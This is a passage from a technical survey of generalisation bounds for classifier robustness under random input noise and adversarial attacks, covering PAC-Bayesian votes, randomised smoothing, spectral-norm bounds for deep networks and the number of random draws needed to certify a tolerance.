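With m = 100, an input with p = 0.001 counts as 0.095, one with p = 0.01 as 0.63, and one with p = 0.03 as 0.95. The stricter risk equals the averaged loss at m = 1, rises with m and never exceeds the worst-case loss.

A bound on the stricter risk also bounds the threshold loss. Each input with p above the tolerance ρ contributes at least 1 − (1 − ρ)^m to the stricter risk, so the share of such inputs is at most the stricter risk divided by this number. For ρ = 0.05 and m = 100 the divisor is 0.994, so dividing by it barely increases the bound.

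Both risks involve the sign of an average, which is hard to optimise. Viallard and colleagues therefore bound the voters' mean linear loss, (1 − y·h(x + u))/2 for voter h and correct label y. For voters that return only +1 or −1, this is the weighted share of voters that are wrong. The vote can be wrong only if that share is at least one half, so the vote's averaged loss is at most twice the voters' mean loss.

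If R is the voters' expected loss under noise and R̂ the estimate from n training inputs with m perturbations each, their theorem is

kl( R̂‖R ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + log((n + 1)/δ) ) / n.

Increasing m, the number of perturbations per input, makes R̂ more accurate but doesn't reduce the penalty. Perturbed copies of one input are not independent, so the usual proof doesn't apply to all nm copies together. The proof instead uses a PAC-Bayesian bound for dependent data, which sorts the data into groups of independent examples. Here there are m groups of size n, each with one copy of every input, so the guarantee is as strong as for n independent examples.

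This trick fails for the stricter risk, which takes a maximum over the perturbations of each input. Viallard and colleagues bound this risk by evaluating each voter on its own worst perturbation of the m, which can only raise the loss. Computing the bound requires every voter's loss on every perturbation. They also derive a looser bound that is easier to optimise, in which all voters face the same perturbation and an extra term measures how much they differ in which perturbation gives them the highest loss.

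### Bounds beside test errors

In their experiments, Viallard and colleagues built votes from decision trees that can learn by gradient descent. They used six two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They trained the trees and Q₀ on about 7,000 examples, chose Q by minimising a bound on another 5,000, and tested the result on about 2,000.

For each image, the researchers ran a PGD attack of length up to 1 against the vote defined by Q₀, then made 100 variants of the result by adding uniform noise of up to 0.01 per pixel. This noise has a typical length of only 0.16, so all 100 variants lie close to a single attacked image. Attacking the vote under Q₀ instead of the final vote keeps the perturbation distribution independent of Q, as the theorem requires.

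The table gives their results for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with trees that return only +1 or −1 and 95% confidence.

| Perturbations in training | Averaged loss on test data | Bound | Risk over 100 draws on test data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 57.7% | 32.5% | 68.4% |
| Uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 19.0% | 45.4% |
| PGD attack plus noise | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 13.7% |

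Every bound was below 100%, and the bounds ranked the three training methods correctly. But when the trees could return any value between −1 and 1, the looser bound for the stricter risk exceeded 100% in every scenario with an attack, even though the test errors were similar.

The factor of two explains much of the gap between 2.1% and 6.5%. If the divergence is close to zero and the voters' training loss is 2.1%, the theorem limits their expected loss to 3.2%, and doubling that gives 6.4%. A divergence that small would mean that most of the learning took place on the first 7,000 examples, and that the other 5,000 served mainly to check the result.

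The bound on the stricter risk is the useful one when a tolerance is set. In the last row, it implies that at most 13.8% of new inputs have p above 0.05 under this perturbation distribution. Applying Markov's inequality to the averaged-loss bound gives 6.5%/0.05, or 130%, which is uninformative.

Viallard and colleagues also argue that their bounds protect against true attacks, because test errors under plain PGD stayed below them (2.8% in the last row), but PGD is only one attack. The averaged loss is never larger than the worst-case loss, so an upper bound on the averaged loss doesn't give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They prove that the two losses differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of noisy and attacked inputs, which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For the CIFAR-10 network that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested,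 the failure rates were 0.7% under uniform noise and 93.7% under attack, so this distance is at least 0.93.

The theorems hold for any perturbation distribution that doesn't depend on Q, so uniform or Gaussian noise can replace the attacks directly, without that step. None of the experiments made this substitution or used more than two classes.

### A non-vacuous bound under attack

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, obtained a guarantee for the worst-case loss by combining PAC-Bayes with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. If the network gives the correct label with probability q under noise of standard deviation τ, no perturbation shorter than

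τ·Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With τ = 0.5 and q = 0.977, the certified length is 1.

Their loss is 0 if the smoothed label is correct and the certified length is at least ε, and 1 otherwise. It is at least the worst-case loss for attacks of length ε, and one can estimate it by sampling, without searching for the worst perturbation. Since it lies between 0 and 1, the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound applies.

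Mustafa and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 4.8 million weights for MNIST and a network with 13 convolutional layers and 41 million weights for CIFAR-10. They trained the centre of Q₀ on half of the MNIST training images and 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They used the remaining images both to train Q, with attacks on the smoothed network, and to compute the bound. For the bound, they drew 300 networks from Q. For each network and image, they used 100 noisy copies to pick the smoothed label and another 10,000 to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability. Training and certification for CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 processors.

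They report the certified risks as curves over the attack length ε. At 97% confidence, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for both datasets, and the bounds "barely exceed" the certified risks on test images. The gap was about the same for both networks, although one has more than eight times as many weights as the other. The CIFAR-10 bounds became vacuous when training omitted the divergence term. When Q₀ used no data, the CIFAR-10 networks did no better than guessing.

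The number of noisy copies also limits these certificates. If all 10,000 copies get the correct label, the lower confidence limit on that label's probability is about 0.9993 at Mustafa and colleagues' chosen confidence level. The longest certifiable attack is then about 1.6 for τ = 0.5 and 0.8 for τ = 0.25. This probably explains why their bounds for τ = 0.25 collapsed at lengths of 0.7 and above.

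Sampling only 300 networks also loosens the bound. The theorem in the main text divides the correction for sampling by the number of training examples, while the version in the appendix divides it by the number of sampled networks. The appendix version is right, because the networks are the independent draws here. If the observed risk is 20%, the correction raises it to about 28% with 300 networks, but dividing by the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images would raise it only to 21%. This difference is large enough to affect how tight the curves are.

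Smoothing matters partly because weight noise makes a model more vulnerable to attacks. An attack of length ε lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the length of its weight vector, and random noise makes that vector longer on average. If the noise is as long as the original vector, the typical length rises by 41%, and so does the reduction in margin. Weight noise also increases the effect of Gaussian input noise of length ε by 41%, but in d dimensions that effect is √d times smaller than the attack's to begin with.

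An earlier workshop version, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that its guarantee covers only randomised networks and only attacks limited by their length, and that it requires a great deal of sampling. Outside neural networks, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayesian certificates for clean and attacked inputs.

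### The same certificate read as a guarantee about noise

The calculation of Mustafa and colleagues contains a guarantee for random noise that needs no attacker. Their procedure counts an image as a success only if the network is correct on at least a share Φ(ε/τ) of its noisy copies. That is the same as requiring p to be at most

ρ = Φ(−ε/τ).

Their count is therefore an estimate of the threshold loss under Gaussian noise, and the same PAC-Bayesian bound applies to it. With τ = 0.5, an attack length of 0.5 corresponds to a tolerance of 15.9%, a length of 1 to 2.3%, and 1.5 to 0.13%. If the certified risk at length 1 were 60%, at most 60% of new images would have p above 2.3%, on average over networks drawn from Q.

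This guarantee applies to the underlying network, so we don't need to smooth the network when we use it. It holds for Gaussian noise at the level used in the calculation. For another kind of noise, we can draw the copies from that distribution and count failures directly, because only the link to attacks requires Gaussian noise.

### From a randomised model to the network in use

Engineers usually deploy a single network with the trained weights, at the centre of Q, rather than a randomised model or a vote. A bound on the average loss over Q doesn't cover that network. Suppose a model has a single weight w, fails on every input if w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and is always correct otherwise. If Q is a standard Gaussian, the average loss is 0.8%, but the model at the centre, where w = 0, fails on every input.

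In practice, adding noise to a trained network's weights usually makes it worse, so the centre tends to perform better than the average over noisy networks. *Rényi Sharpness* assumes that this noise does not lower the loss on new data. Under that assumption, a PAC-Bayesian bound on the average loss also holds for the centre. But checking the assumption requires held-out examples, which could be used to test the network directly.

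One option with a proven guarantee is to draw a single network h from Q and keep it. A disintegrated bound, such as those in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024), holds with high probability over both the sample and the draw. It replaces the divergence with log(Q(h)/Q₀(h)). With the Gaussian noise above and a divergence of 5,000, this logarithm has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 100, so the penalty is about the same. The drawback is that the network in use has noisy weights.

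For votes, the factor of two is sometimes too pessimistic. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) relates the loss of any fixed classifier h to the average loss under Q. If a is the average loss under Q on inputs that h gets right, and b is the average on inputs it gets wrong, then

L(h) = ( L(Q) − a ) / ( b − a ).

A vote is wrong only where at least half of the voters are wrong, so b is at least 1/2. Setting a = 0 then gives the factor of two. If L(Q) is 3.2%, a is 1% and b is 80%, the vote's loss is only 2.8%. All three quantities depend on unseen data, so the method needs a separate PAC-Bayesian bound for each. The formula also holds for a single network, but it is of little use if the noisy networks err no more often on h's mistakes than elsewhere, because b − a is then close to zero.

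Another approach limits how much the network's scores can change when noise is added to its weights. If no score changes by more than a quarter of the required margin, a bound on the noisy networks also gives a bound on the network without noise. This leads to the spectral-norm bounds, which depend on how much each layer can stretch its input. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) extends the margin approach to a majority vote on noisy inputs.

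Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, avoid margins. Writing w for the trained weights at the centre of Q, they start from an exact identity and obtain

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + Ω + (PAC-Bayesian penalty),

Ω = [ L(w) − L(Q) ] − [ L̂(w) − L̂(Q) ].

The extra term Ω is the difference between the increase in loss that weight noise causes on the training data and the increase it causes on new data. Suppose the noise raises the loss from 4% to 6% on training data and from 7% to 8% on new data. The increases are two points and one point, so Ω is one percentage point. If the noise raises both losses equally, Ω is zero and moving to a single network adds nothing to the bound.

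Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound Ω through the Rademacher complexity of the difference that weight noise makes to the loss. Their bound depends on the slope and curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the weights. Reducing the weight noise shrinks Ω but increases the divergence. All the added terms vanish as the sample grows, which is not true of some margin-based bounds. The theory requires a smooth loss and a smooth network, so it does not apply directly to the 0-1 loss or to networks with the usual kinked activation functions.

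So far, the bounds have given useful values only for simple models. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers on MNIST, their bound in kl form was lower than a standard Rademacher bound at every weight limit they tried. For networks with one hidden layer, their bound and an earlier margin-based one both equalled 1 at the true sample size, so the researchers could compare the two only by assuming a sample of between 6 billion and 100 billion images. They also replaced some maxima over all permitted weights with the largest values seen in training, so even those figures are optimistic.

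*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* questions the value of such conversions, since Rademacher complexity can bound a single network's generalisation error directly and often more finely. The linear MNIST result is evidence that the conversions are useful, although the new method relies on Rademacher complexity to control Ω.

The conversion also applies to random input noise if the aim is a low averaged loss. When the training data are noisy images, the theorem covers a smooth substitute for the averaged loss. It doesn't cover the threshold loss, because that loss jumps at ρ and the bound on Ω requires smoothness. For the threshold loss, the available PAC-Bayesian guarantees still apply only to a randomised network, a vote or one network drawn from Q.

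## How do the bounds depend on the network's architecture?

The bounds depend mainly on the network's number of layers, their width and the size of their weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and then applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so a layer with spectral norm 2 can at most double that distance, and five such layers can multiply it by up to 2⁵ = 32.

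Changes in the weights grow in the same way. If we alter the first of the five layers slightly, the other four can magnify the effect by a factor of 16. A class that permits large norms therefore contains more networks with noticeably different outputs, and these can match more patterns of random signs.

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, another common measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is at least as large as the spectral norm, and for an H × H matrix it can be up to √H times as large.

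For ordinary losses, a proof called layer peeling bounds the Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time. Each removal costs a factor proportional to that layer's norm. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir refined the argument in 2018. If the inputs have length at most B and the k layers have Frobenius norms of at most M₁, …, M_k, the complexity of the outputs is at most of order

B √k · M₁M₂⋯M_k / √n.

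Width doesn't appear here, except through the norms.

### Comparing two networks under attack

Layer peeling fails for the worst-case loss. The perturbation that does the most damage to a five-layer network is usually not the one that does the most damage to its first four layers, so removing the last layer leaves perturbations that were chosen for the five-layer network.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) avoids peeling by bounding the covering number. This is the smallest number of networks that can be chosen so that every network in the class has nearly the same worst-case losses as one of those chosen. Earlier bounds applied only to networks with at most two layers, or replaced the worst-case loss with a loss that was easier to analyse.

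A covering argument needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the worst-case loss, even though they can change which perturbation is worst. For any picture, two networks' worst-case losses differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at some perturbed version of it, which Xiao, Fan and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. Suppose network A has a worst-case loss of 0.9, reached at perturbation u, and network B has a worst-case loss of 0.7, reached at a different perturbation. B's loss at u is at most 0.7, so the two networks' ordinary losses at u differ by at least 0.2, which is the difference between their worst-case losses.

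The rest of the proof swaps the layers of one network for those of the other, one at a time. Changing a layer by δ changes the output by at most δ(B + ε) times the norm limits of the other layers, where ε is the length of the attack. It is then enough to cover each weight matrix with a fine grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of weights N. For the ramp loss with margin γ, the result is

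R̂(G_adv) ≤ ( 48 / (γ√n) ) · (B + ε) · √( N log(3k) ) · M₁M₂⋯M_k.

For two layers, this improves on the bound of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √log n.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε)M₁⋯M_k/√n for some activation function and some dataset. A better proof therefore cannot remove the product of the norm limits, M₁⋯M_k, as long as those limits define the class. But the lower bound contains no √N, so the √N in the upper bound may come from the method of proof. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) likewise treats the covering number of the worst-case losses as the main problem.

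### Weight noise under attack

One can derive a PAC-Bayesian bound for a single network by adding noise to its weights and checking that the margins barely move. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used this method in 2017 to bound the ordinary loss. Xiao, Sun and Luo extended it to the worst-case loss in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023).

Suppose noise U_j is added to the weights W_j of each layer, with ‖U_j‖₂ at most ‖W_j‖₂/k. The difference between the scores of any two classes then changes by at most

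2eB · ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_k‖₂ · Σ ‖U_j‖₂/‖W_j‖₂,

where e is about 2.72. Under attack, the relevant quantity is the smallest such difference over all allowed perturbations. By the same reasoning as for networks A and B, this minimum cannot change by more than the difference itself changes at some perturbed input. Perturbed inputs have length at most B + ε, so we only need to replace B with B + ε.

The noise must be small enough to keep these changes below γ/2 at least half the time. A large product of norms forces the noise to be tiny, and tiny noise makes the divergence large. With a prior centred at zero and noise of standard deviation s, the divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s². For k layers of width at most H, this gives a gap between the worst-case loss on new data and the training loss at margin γ of at most order

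√( ( (B + ε)² k² H log(kH) Φ + log(kn/δ) ) / (γ²n) ),

Φ = ‖W₁‖₂²⋯‖W_k‖₂² · Σ ‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖₂².

Φ is the spectral complexity of the network. The bound applies to the trained network itself, without any randomisation.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse had attempted the same extension in 2018. They tracked each network's scores at its own attacked inputs, which can move a long way when the weights change. To control this, they assumed that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at least κ at every input near the data. Their spectral complexity contains an extra factor that depends on

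C = (ε/κ) · ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_k‖₂ · ( ‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂ + … + ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_k‖₂ ).

For five layers, each with spectral norm 2, C is 1,984 times ε/κ, or nearly 20,000 when ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) restate the factor as (1 + C)², which makes the whole bound about 20,000 times larger. Xiao, Sun and Luo write the factor as 1 + C, which makes the bound about 140 times larger.

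The gradient assumption also conflicts with successful training. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes where a network is confident and correct, so κ must be close to zero, and the bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero. Xiao, Sun and Luo need no such assumption, and their C is effectively zero. Their bound covers the true worst case, while Farnia and colleagues proved separate bounds for three particular attacks. In 2022, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft found another way to calculate the covering number under attack, but according to Xiao, Sun and Luo, the resulting bounds are still notably larger than those for ordinary losses.

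### What the formulas give in numbers

Take a network with five 100 × 100 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 2. The product of the squared spectral norms is 4⁵ = 1,024. If each squared Frobenius norm is 10 times the squared spectral norm, the sum in Φ is 50, so Φ is 1,024 × 50 = 51,200. Suppose the attacked inputs have length at most 1, the margin is 1 and there are 60,000 training examples.

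With the constants from the proof, the PAC-Bayesian penalty is about 15,000, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing every spectral norm to 1, while keeping the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm fixed, removes the factor of 32 due to the product of spectral norms, but the penalty is still about 470. The Rademacher bound is looser because it multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, which are about 6.3 each here, giving a complexity term 2R̂(G_adv) of about 1.5 million.

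Depth makes this much worse. If each of 19 layers has spectral norm 2, the product of the squared norms is about 275 billion. Xiao, Sun and Luo evaluated their bound for VGG-19, an image network with 19 layers of weights. The table compares the bounds with the measured gaps, where a bound of 1 corresponds to 100%.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, measured gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
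| Ordinary training, bound | 13,300 | 1.34 billion | 341 billion |
| Adversarial training, measured gap under attack | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Adversarial training, bound under attack | 32,300 | 59.7 billion | 16.6 trillion |

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with the same weights and margin, the CIFAR-10 bound under attack would fall below 1 only with about 2 × 10²⁶ training images.

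Although the bound is vacuous, it correctly ranks networks that share a dataset or a training method, but it doesn't rank all the networks correctly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a larger gap than the ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network, 51% against 24%, but a smaller bound. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also multiplies the bound by 45 but the gap by less than 6.

Xiao, Sun and Luo suggest that robustness generalises badly because adversarial training produces weights with a higher spectral complexity. Xiao, Fan and colleagues found larger products of weight norms after adversarial training in all their experiments with VGG networks. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced both the product and the generalisation gap but raised the training error. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio of norm product to margin they reached this way was 6.0 trillion,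 compared with 1.9 trillion after ordinary training.

Larger weights can't be the whole explanation, though. Xiao, Fan and colleagues adversarially trained a VGG-19 that had a gap of 26% on clean photographs and 59% under attack, with the same weights in both cases. B + ε is only about 16% larger than B, because an attack of 8/255 per pixel value has length 8.7 after scaling, compared with 55.4 for a scaled photograph. Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute the difference in gaps to the larger constant in their bound under attack, but most of that increase comes from the width factor, which may be a product of the proof. Smaller margins under attack may also contribute.

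### Replacing the worst perturbation with an average

Random noise avoids the difficulty these proofs were designed to solve. We can draw the noise before choosing the network, so the same noisy image passes through every layer and layer peeling works again. We also don't need an intermediate adversarial example, because the averages of two losses never differ by more than the average absolute difference between them. The argument requires no assumption about gradients.

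Combining the averaging inequality with contraction and the peeling bound gives, for networks with one output score and a λ-Lipschitz loss, a complexity of at most order

λ √(B² + s²) · √k · M₁M₂⋯M_k / √n,

where s is now the typical length of the noise. Width has disappeared, and noise increases the input factor much less than an attack of the same length does. For the five-layer example, the complexity is still about 90 before constants, so the bound remains vacuous.

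Wang, Webb and Rainforth published essentially this argument in 2019 and used a spectral-norm bound for deep networks to complete their theorem. A bound for the averaged loss of deep networks therefore exists, although neither paper by Xiao and coauthors includes one.

The threshold loss needs a different argument. The margin method works here even though the loss jumps at ρ. Suppose the input noise never exceeds length s, and the weight noise changes every difference between two scores by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies a noisy picture, the network with noisy weights has a margin below γ/2 there, and wherever that happens the trained network has a margin below γ. These inclusions hold for each perturbation, so they also hold for the share of perturbations that exceeds the tolerance. The PAC-Bayesian bound then gives

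The share of new inputs with p > ρ is at most the share of training inputs that have a margin of at most γ on more than a share ρ of perturbations, plus a penalty.

The penalty is the same as in Xiao, Sun and Luo, with s in place of ε. Unlike the smoothness-based conversion of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, this covers the threshold loss of a single network. It is unclear whether anyone has published it.

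For the same weights, noise of length up to s has the same penalty as an attack of length s. The training term improves, because a picture no longer counts as a failure when a few rare perturbations bring its margin below γ. Training on noise might also lead to smaller weights than adversarial training, but neither paper measured this.

### Does robustness require a larger network?

The bounds so far get worse as networks grow. A separate line of work, which began with Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 "law of robustness", finds that fitting noisy data robustly requires many parameters. Their result concerns functions with a limited slope, so it doesn't apply directly to classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another.

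von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a version for classifiers. They define class stability S as the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different predicted label. Their theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope stays close to its mean on almost all of the data. A uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 has this property. Nobody knows whether real photographs do.

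Suppose the best classifier in a finite class has an error rate of at least η, for example because some labels are wrong, and a trained classifier's training error is at least η lower than that best rate. Under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions and with enough data, its stability is then, with high probability, at most

max{ (3K/η) √( cP/(nd) ), √( (8c/d) log(6K/η) ) }.

Here P is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. P is roughly the number of parameters and must be at least n. K is an unspecified constant, and c describes how concentrated the data are. For S to stay well above zero when d is large, P must be of order nd. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 photographs of 3,072 values each, nd is about 150 million.

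The proof uses a Rademacher bound for ordinary classification error whose main term is proportional to √(P/(nd))/S. Extra parameters therefore loosen the bound less when the classifiers are more stable. A similar result holds for infinite classes, but it requires a stronger kind of stability, measured by the average size of the score divided by its largest slope. Distance to the boundary isn't enough in that case. For example, the classifiers sign(w·tanh(x)) all have their boundary at x = 0, but changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses every label.

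This law constrains probabilistic robustness much less. The second term in the maximum doesn't depend on P, so the theorem's upper bound on S never falls below order 1/√d, or about 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 0.1 moves an input towards a flat boundary by only about 0.1/√d. A boundary at distance 1/√d is ten standard deviations away, so the noise almost never pushes the input across it. Constants and curved boundaries could change these numbers, but the theorem doesn't show that a network needs nd parameters to withstand random noise.

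Von Berg and colleagues trained convolutional networks and fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each, all to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width and followed test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not. They estimated distances to the decision boundary by strengthening an attack until the label changed, so a weak attack would make a network look more stable than it is. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy.

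*Does Order Matter* connects the law to the generalisation gap under attack for models that predict a number and are trained with squared loss. Suppose random label noise has variance 0.1, so that no model can have an expected loss below 0.1. If a model fits its training labels perfectly, and an attack can change its output by at most 0.1, its training loss under attack is at most 0.01. Its gap is therefore at least 0.09. The same lower bound holds for the averaged squared loss, because random input noise of the same maximum length as the attack raises the training loss no more than the attack does, and it cannot help the model predict label noise on new inputs.

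The paper then proves that a model which fits noisy labels must have a slope of at least order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.0035, so the growth with n is negligible for images. Considering attacks doesn't change this order when the analysis covers the whole class of models, but for the subset with a small loss under attack, the bound on the slope also depends on the attack radius.

### Residual networks and transformers

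Xiao, Sun and Luo's theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks. Xiao, Fan and colleagues state that their bound extends to convolutional layers, which also multiply their input by a matrix, though one with many repeated weights.

Residual networks add each layer's input to its output, so a layer of spectral norm 2 can stretch distances by a factor of 3. Xiao, Sun and Luo prove a bound for a simplified residual network in which ‖W_j‖₂ + 1 replaces ‖W_j‖₂ in the product and in the denominators. For five layers of norm 2, the product of the squared factors is 59,049 instead of 1,024. Even for layers of norm 0.1, the product reaches about 13,800 with 50 layers.

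The proof for residual networks doesn't specify how to choose the weight noise. For fully connected networks, this step rescales the layers to have equal norms without changing the network's output, which isn't possible when each layer's input is added to its output. Using a different noise level for each layer should fix this, but it makes the logarithmic term somewhat larger.

Less work covers transformers, which process an input as a sequence of parts and use attention to combine information from them. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) bounds the ordinary loss for single-head, multi-head and multi-layer models, and leaves PAC-Bayesian bounds to future work. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) studies Rademacher complexity with and without attacks, but for in-context regression, where a transformer predicts a number from examples included in its input. Jin and colleagues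 test their training method on two vision transformers, but their theorem covers only fully connected ReLU networks.

No one therefore appears to have worked out a norm-based bound on the generalisation gap under attack for full-size residual networks, with their pooling and normalisation layers, or for transformers that classify images. The approach of Xiao, Sun and Luo would give such a bound for any architecture once someone bounds the effect of weight noise on the margins at ordinary inputs.

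The averaged loss is again easier to bound, since any bound for ordinary learning also applies to noisy inputs that meet its conditions. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* allows unbounded inputs with Gaussian-like tails, so its bounds should still apply when Gaussian noise is added to the data. Bounding the threshold loss for transformers would require the same analysis of weight noise as bounding the loss under attacks, and that analysis is missing.

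### Measures meant to predict the gap

If a bound is vacuous, some quantity in it may still predict which networks generalise well. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, derive such a quantity from a PAC-Bayesian bound. Noise of standard deviation s_j in layer j adds two costs to the bound, one from the divergence and one from the increase in training loss:

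‖W_j‖_F² / (2t s_j²) + s_j² Tr(H_j).

Here t is a free parameter of the bound, and Tr(H_j) measures the curvature of the training loss under attack as the weights of layer j change. More noise lowers the first cost and raises the second. At the best noise level, their sum is √(2/t) times ‖W_j‖_F √Tr(H_j). Adding up the layers gives the weight-curvature index,

Σ ‖W_j‖_F √Tr(H_j).

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes a plain sum of norms or curvatures, but not the predictions or the index.

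The index is not itself a bound, because its derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic and drops the difference between the trained network's expected loss and the average over copies with noisy weights. Dropping this difference is harmless if weight noise never lowers the loss on new data, which *Rényi Sharpness* also assumes.

Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Over 200 passes through the data, the index and the gap under attack followed similar curves. Xu and Zhang call the correlation strong, but the main text gives only plots as evidence, with no correlation coefficient. Any two quantities that both rise late in training will look related, and curves for one architecture can't show whether the index can be used to choose the better of two.

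Xu and Zhang also used the index to adjust the learning rate. Final accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.35% to 52.98%. However, the baseline had reached 53.04% earlier in training, and the best accuracy with the index was 53.80%, so stopping the baseline early would have achieved most of the improvement. The index takes a lot of computation and fluctuates a lot for reasons they don't yet understand.

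Jin and colleagues give a PAC-Bayesian bound that allows the noise in different weights to be correlated, and they train networks to reduce a measure of this correlation. But both terms in the bound that involve correlation are smallest when there is none. The bound is then the same as that of Xiao, Sun and Luo, apart from constants and logarithms, so allowing correlations does not make it tighter.

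Other measures have predicted the generalisation gap less well. Xu and Zhang cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which no single measure reliably predicted the gap under attack, and larger margins often went with larger gaps. For ordinary generalisation, von Berg and colleagues cite a comparison of more than forty measures by Jiang and colleagues (2019). Margins were among the few consistent predictors in that comparison, and many norm-based measures correlated negatively with generalisation. None of these studies tested how well a measure predicts the gap under random noise.

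## When is testing on held-out data enough, and how many random perturbations does it take?

For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the norm-based bound on the gap was in the billions, although the measured gap after ordinary training was 9%. Testing a trained network on held-out images gives a far better estimate. A sceptic may fairly ask why researchers derive bounds from training data at all.

### The test-set bound

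Suppose we finish training, collect n fresh labelled pictures and add one random perturbation to each. The network is now fixed, so each noisy picture is an independent trial that fails with probability L, the averaged loss. By Hoeffding's bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, L exceeds the observed error rate by at most √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ). With 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, that is 1.2 percentage points. The bound has no complexity term, so it doesn't depend on depth, width or weight norms and holds equally for a small network, a majority vote or a transformer.

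An exact calculation gives a still tighter bound. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the bound is the largest L at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) credits the test-set bound to Langford in 2005. For example, the noise-trained network of Wang, Webb and Rainforth misclassified 7.6% of noisy test photographs. If that means 760 errors in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality limits the averaged loss to 8.8%, and the exact calculation to 8.1%.

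The bound requires that nobody used the test pictures to choose the network. But choosing the best of several networks on the test set increases the allowance only from 1.2 points to 1.9 for 100 networks and 2.9 for a million, provided that all the candidates existed before anyone saw the test results.

### How many draws the threshold loss needs

Testing one random perturbation per picture is enough to estimate the averaged loss but not the threshold loss. If one network fails on 3% of the perturbations of every picture, and another fails on every perturbation of 3% of pictures and never on the rest, their test results have the same distribution, but their threshold losses at a tolerance of 0.05 are 0 and 3%.

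More draws help, but m draws per picture determine only the averages of p, p², …, pᵐ across pictures, and these don't determine the share of pictures whose p exceeds the tolerance. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) classifies threshold robustness as "unverifiable from samples". That is right for the exact value, but sampling can still give an upper limit on the share.

The simplest way to certify one picture is to draw random perturbations and check that none of them causes a failure. If the failure probability p were 0.01 or more, m draws would produce no failures with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. This drops below 5% at m = 299, so 299 draws without a failure certify that p is below 0.01 at 95% confidence. To certify 10,000 pictures at once, we divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, and each picture then needs 1,215 draws without a failure.

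| Tolerance | Draws for one picture | Draws per picture for 10,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 238 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,215 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12,200 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 12.2 million |

The number of draws grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance, while going from one picture to 10,000 only multiplies it by about four.

Requiring zero failures can reject pictures that are well within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a picture with failure probability p = 0.003 gets through 299 draws without a failure only 41% of the time. Mu and Lim use the exact binomial test, which allows some failures but needs more draws. With 1,049 draws, a picture can fail up to five times and still pass at the same confidence, and the picture with p = 0.003 then passes about 90% of the time.

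### The bias from too few draws

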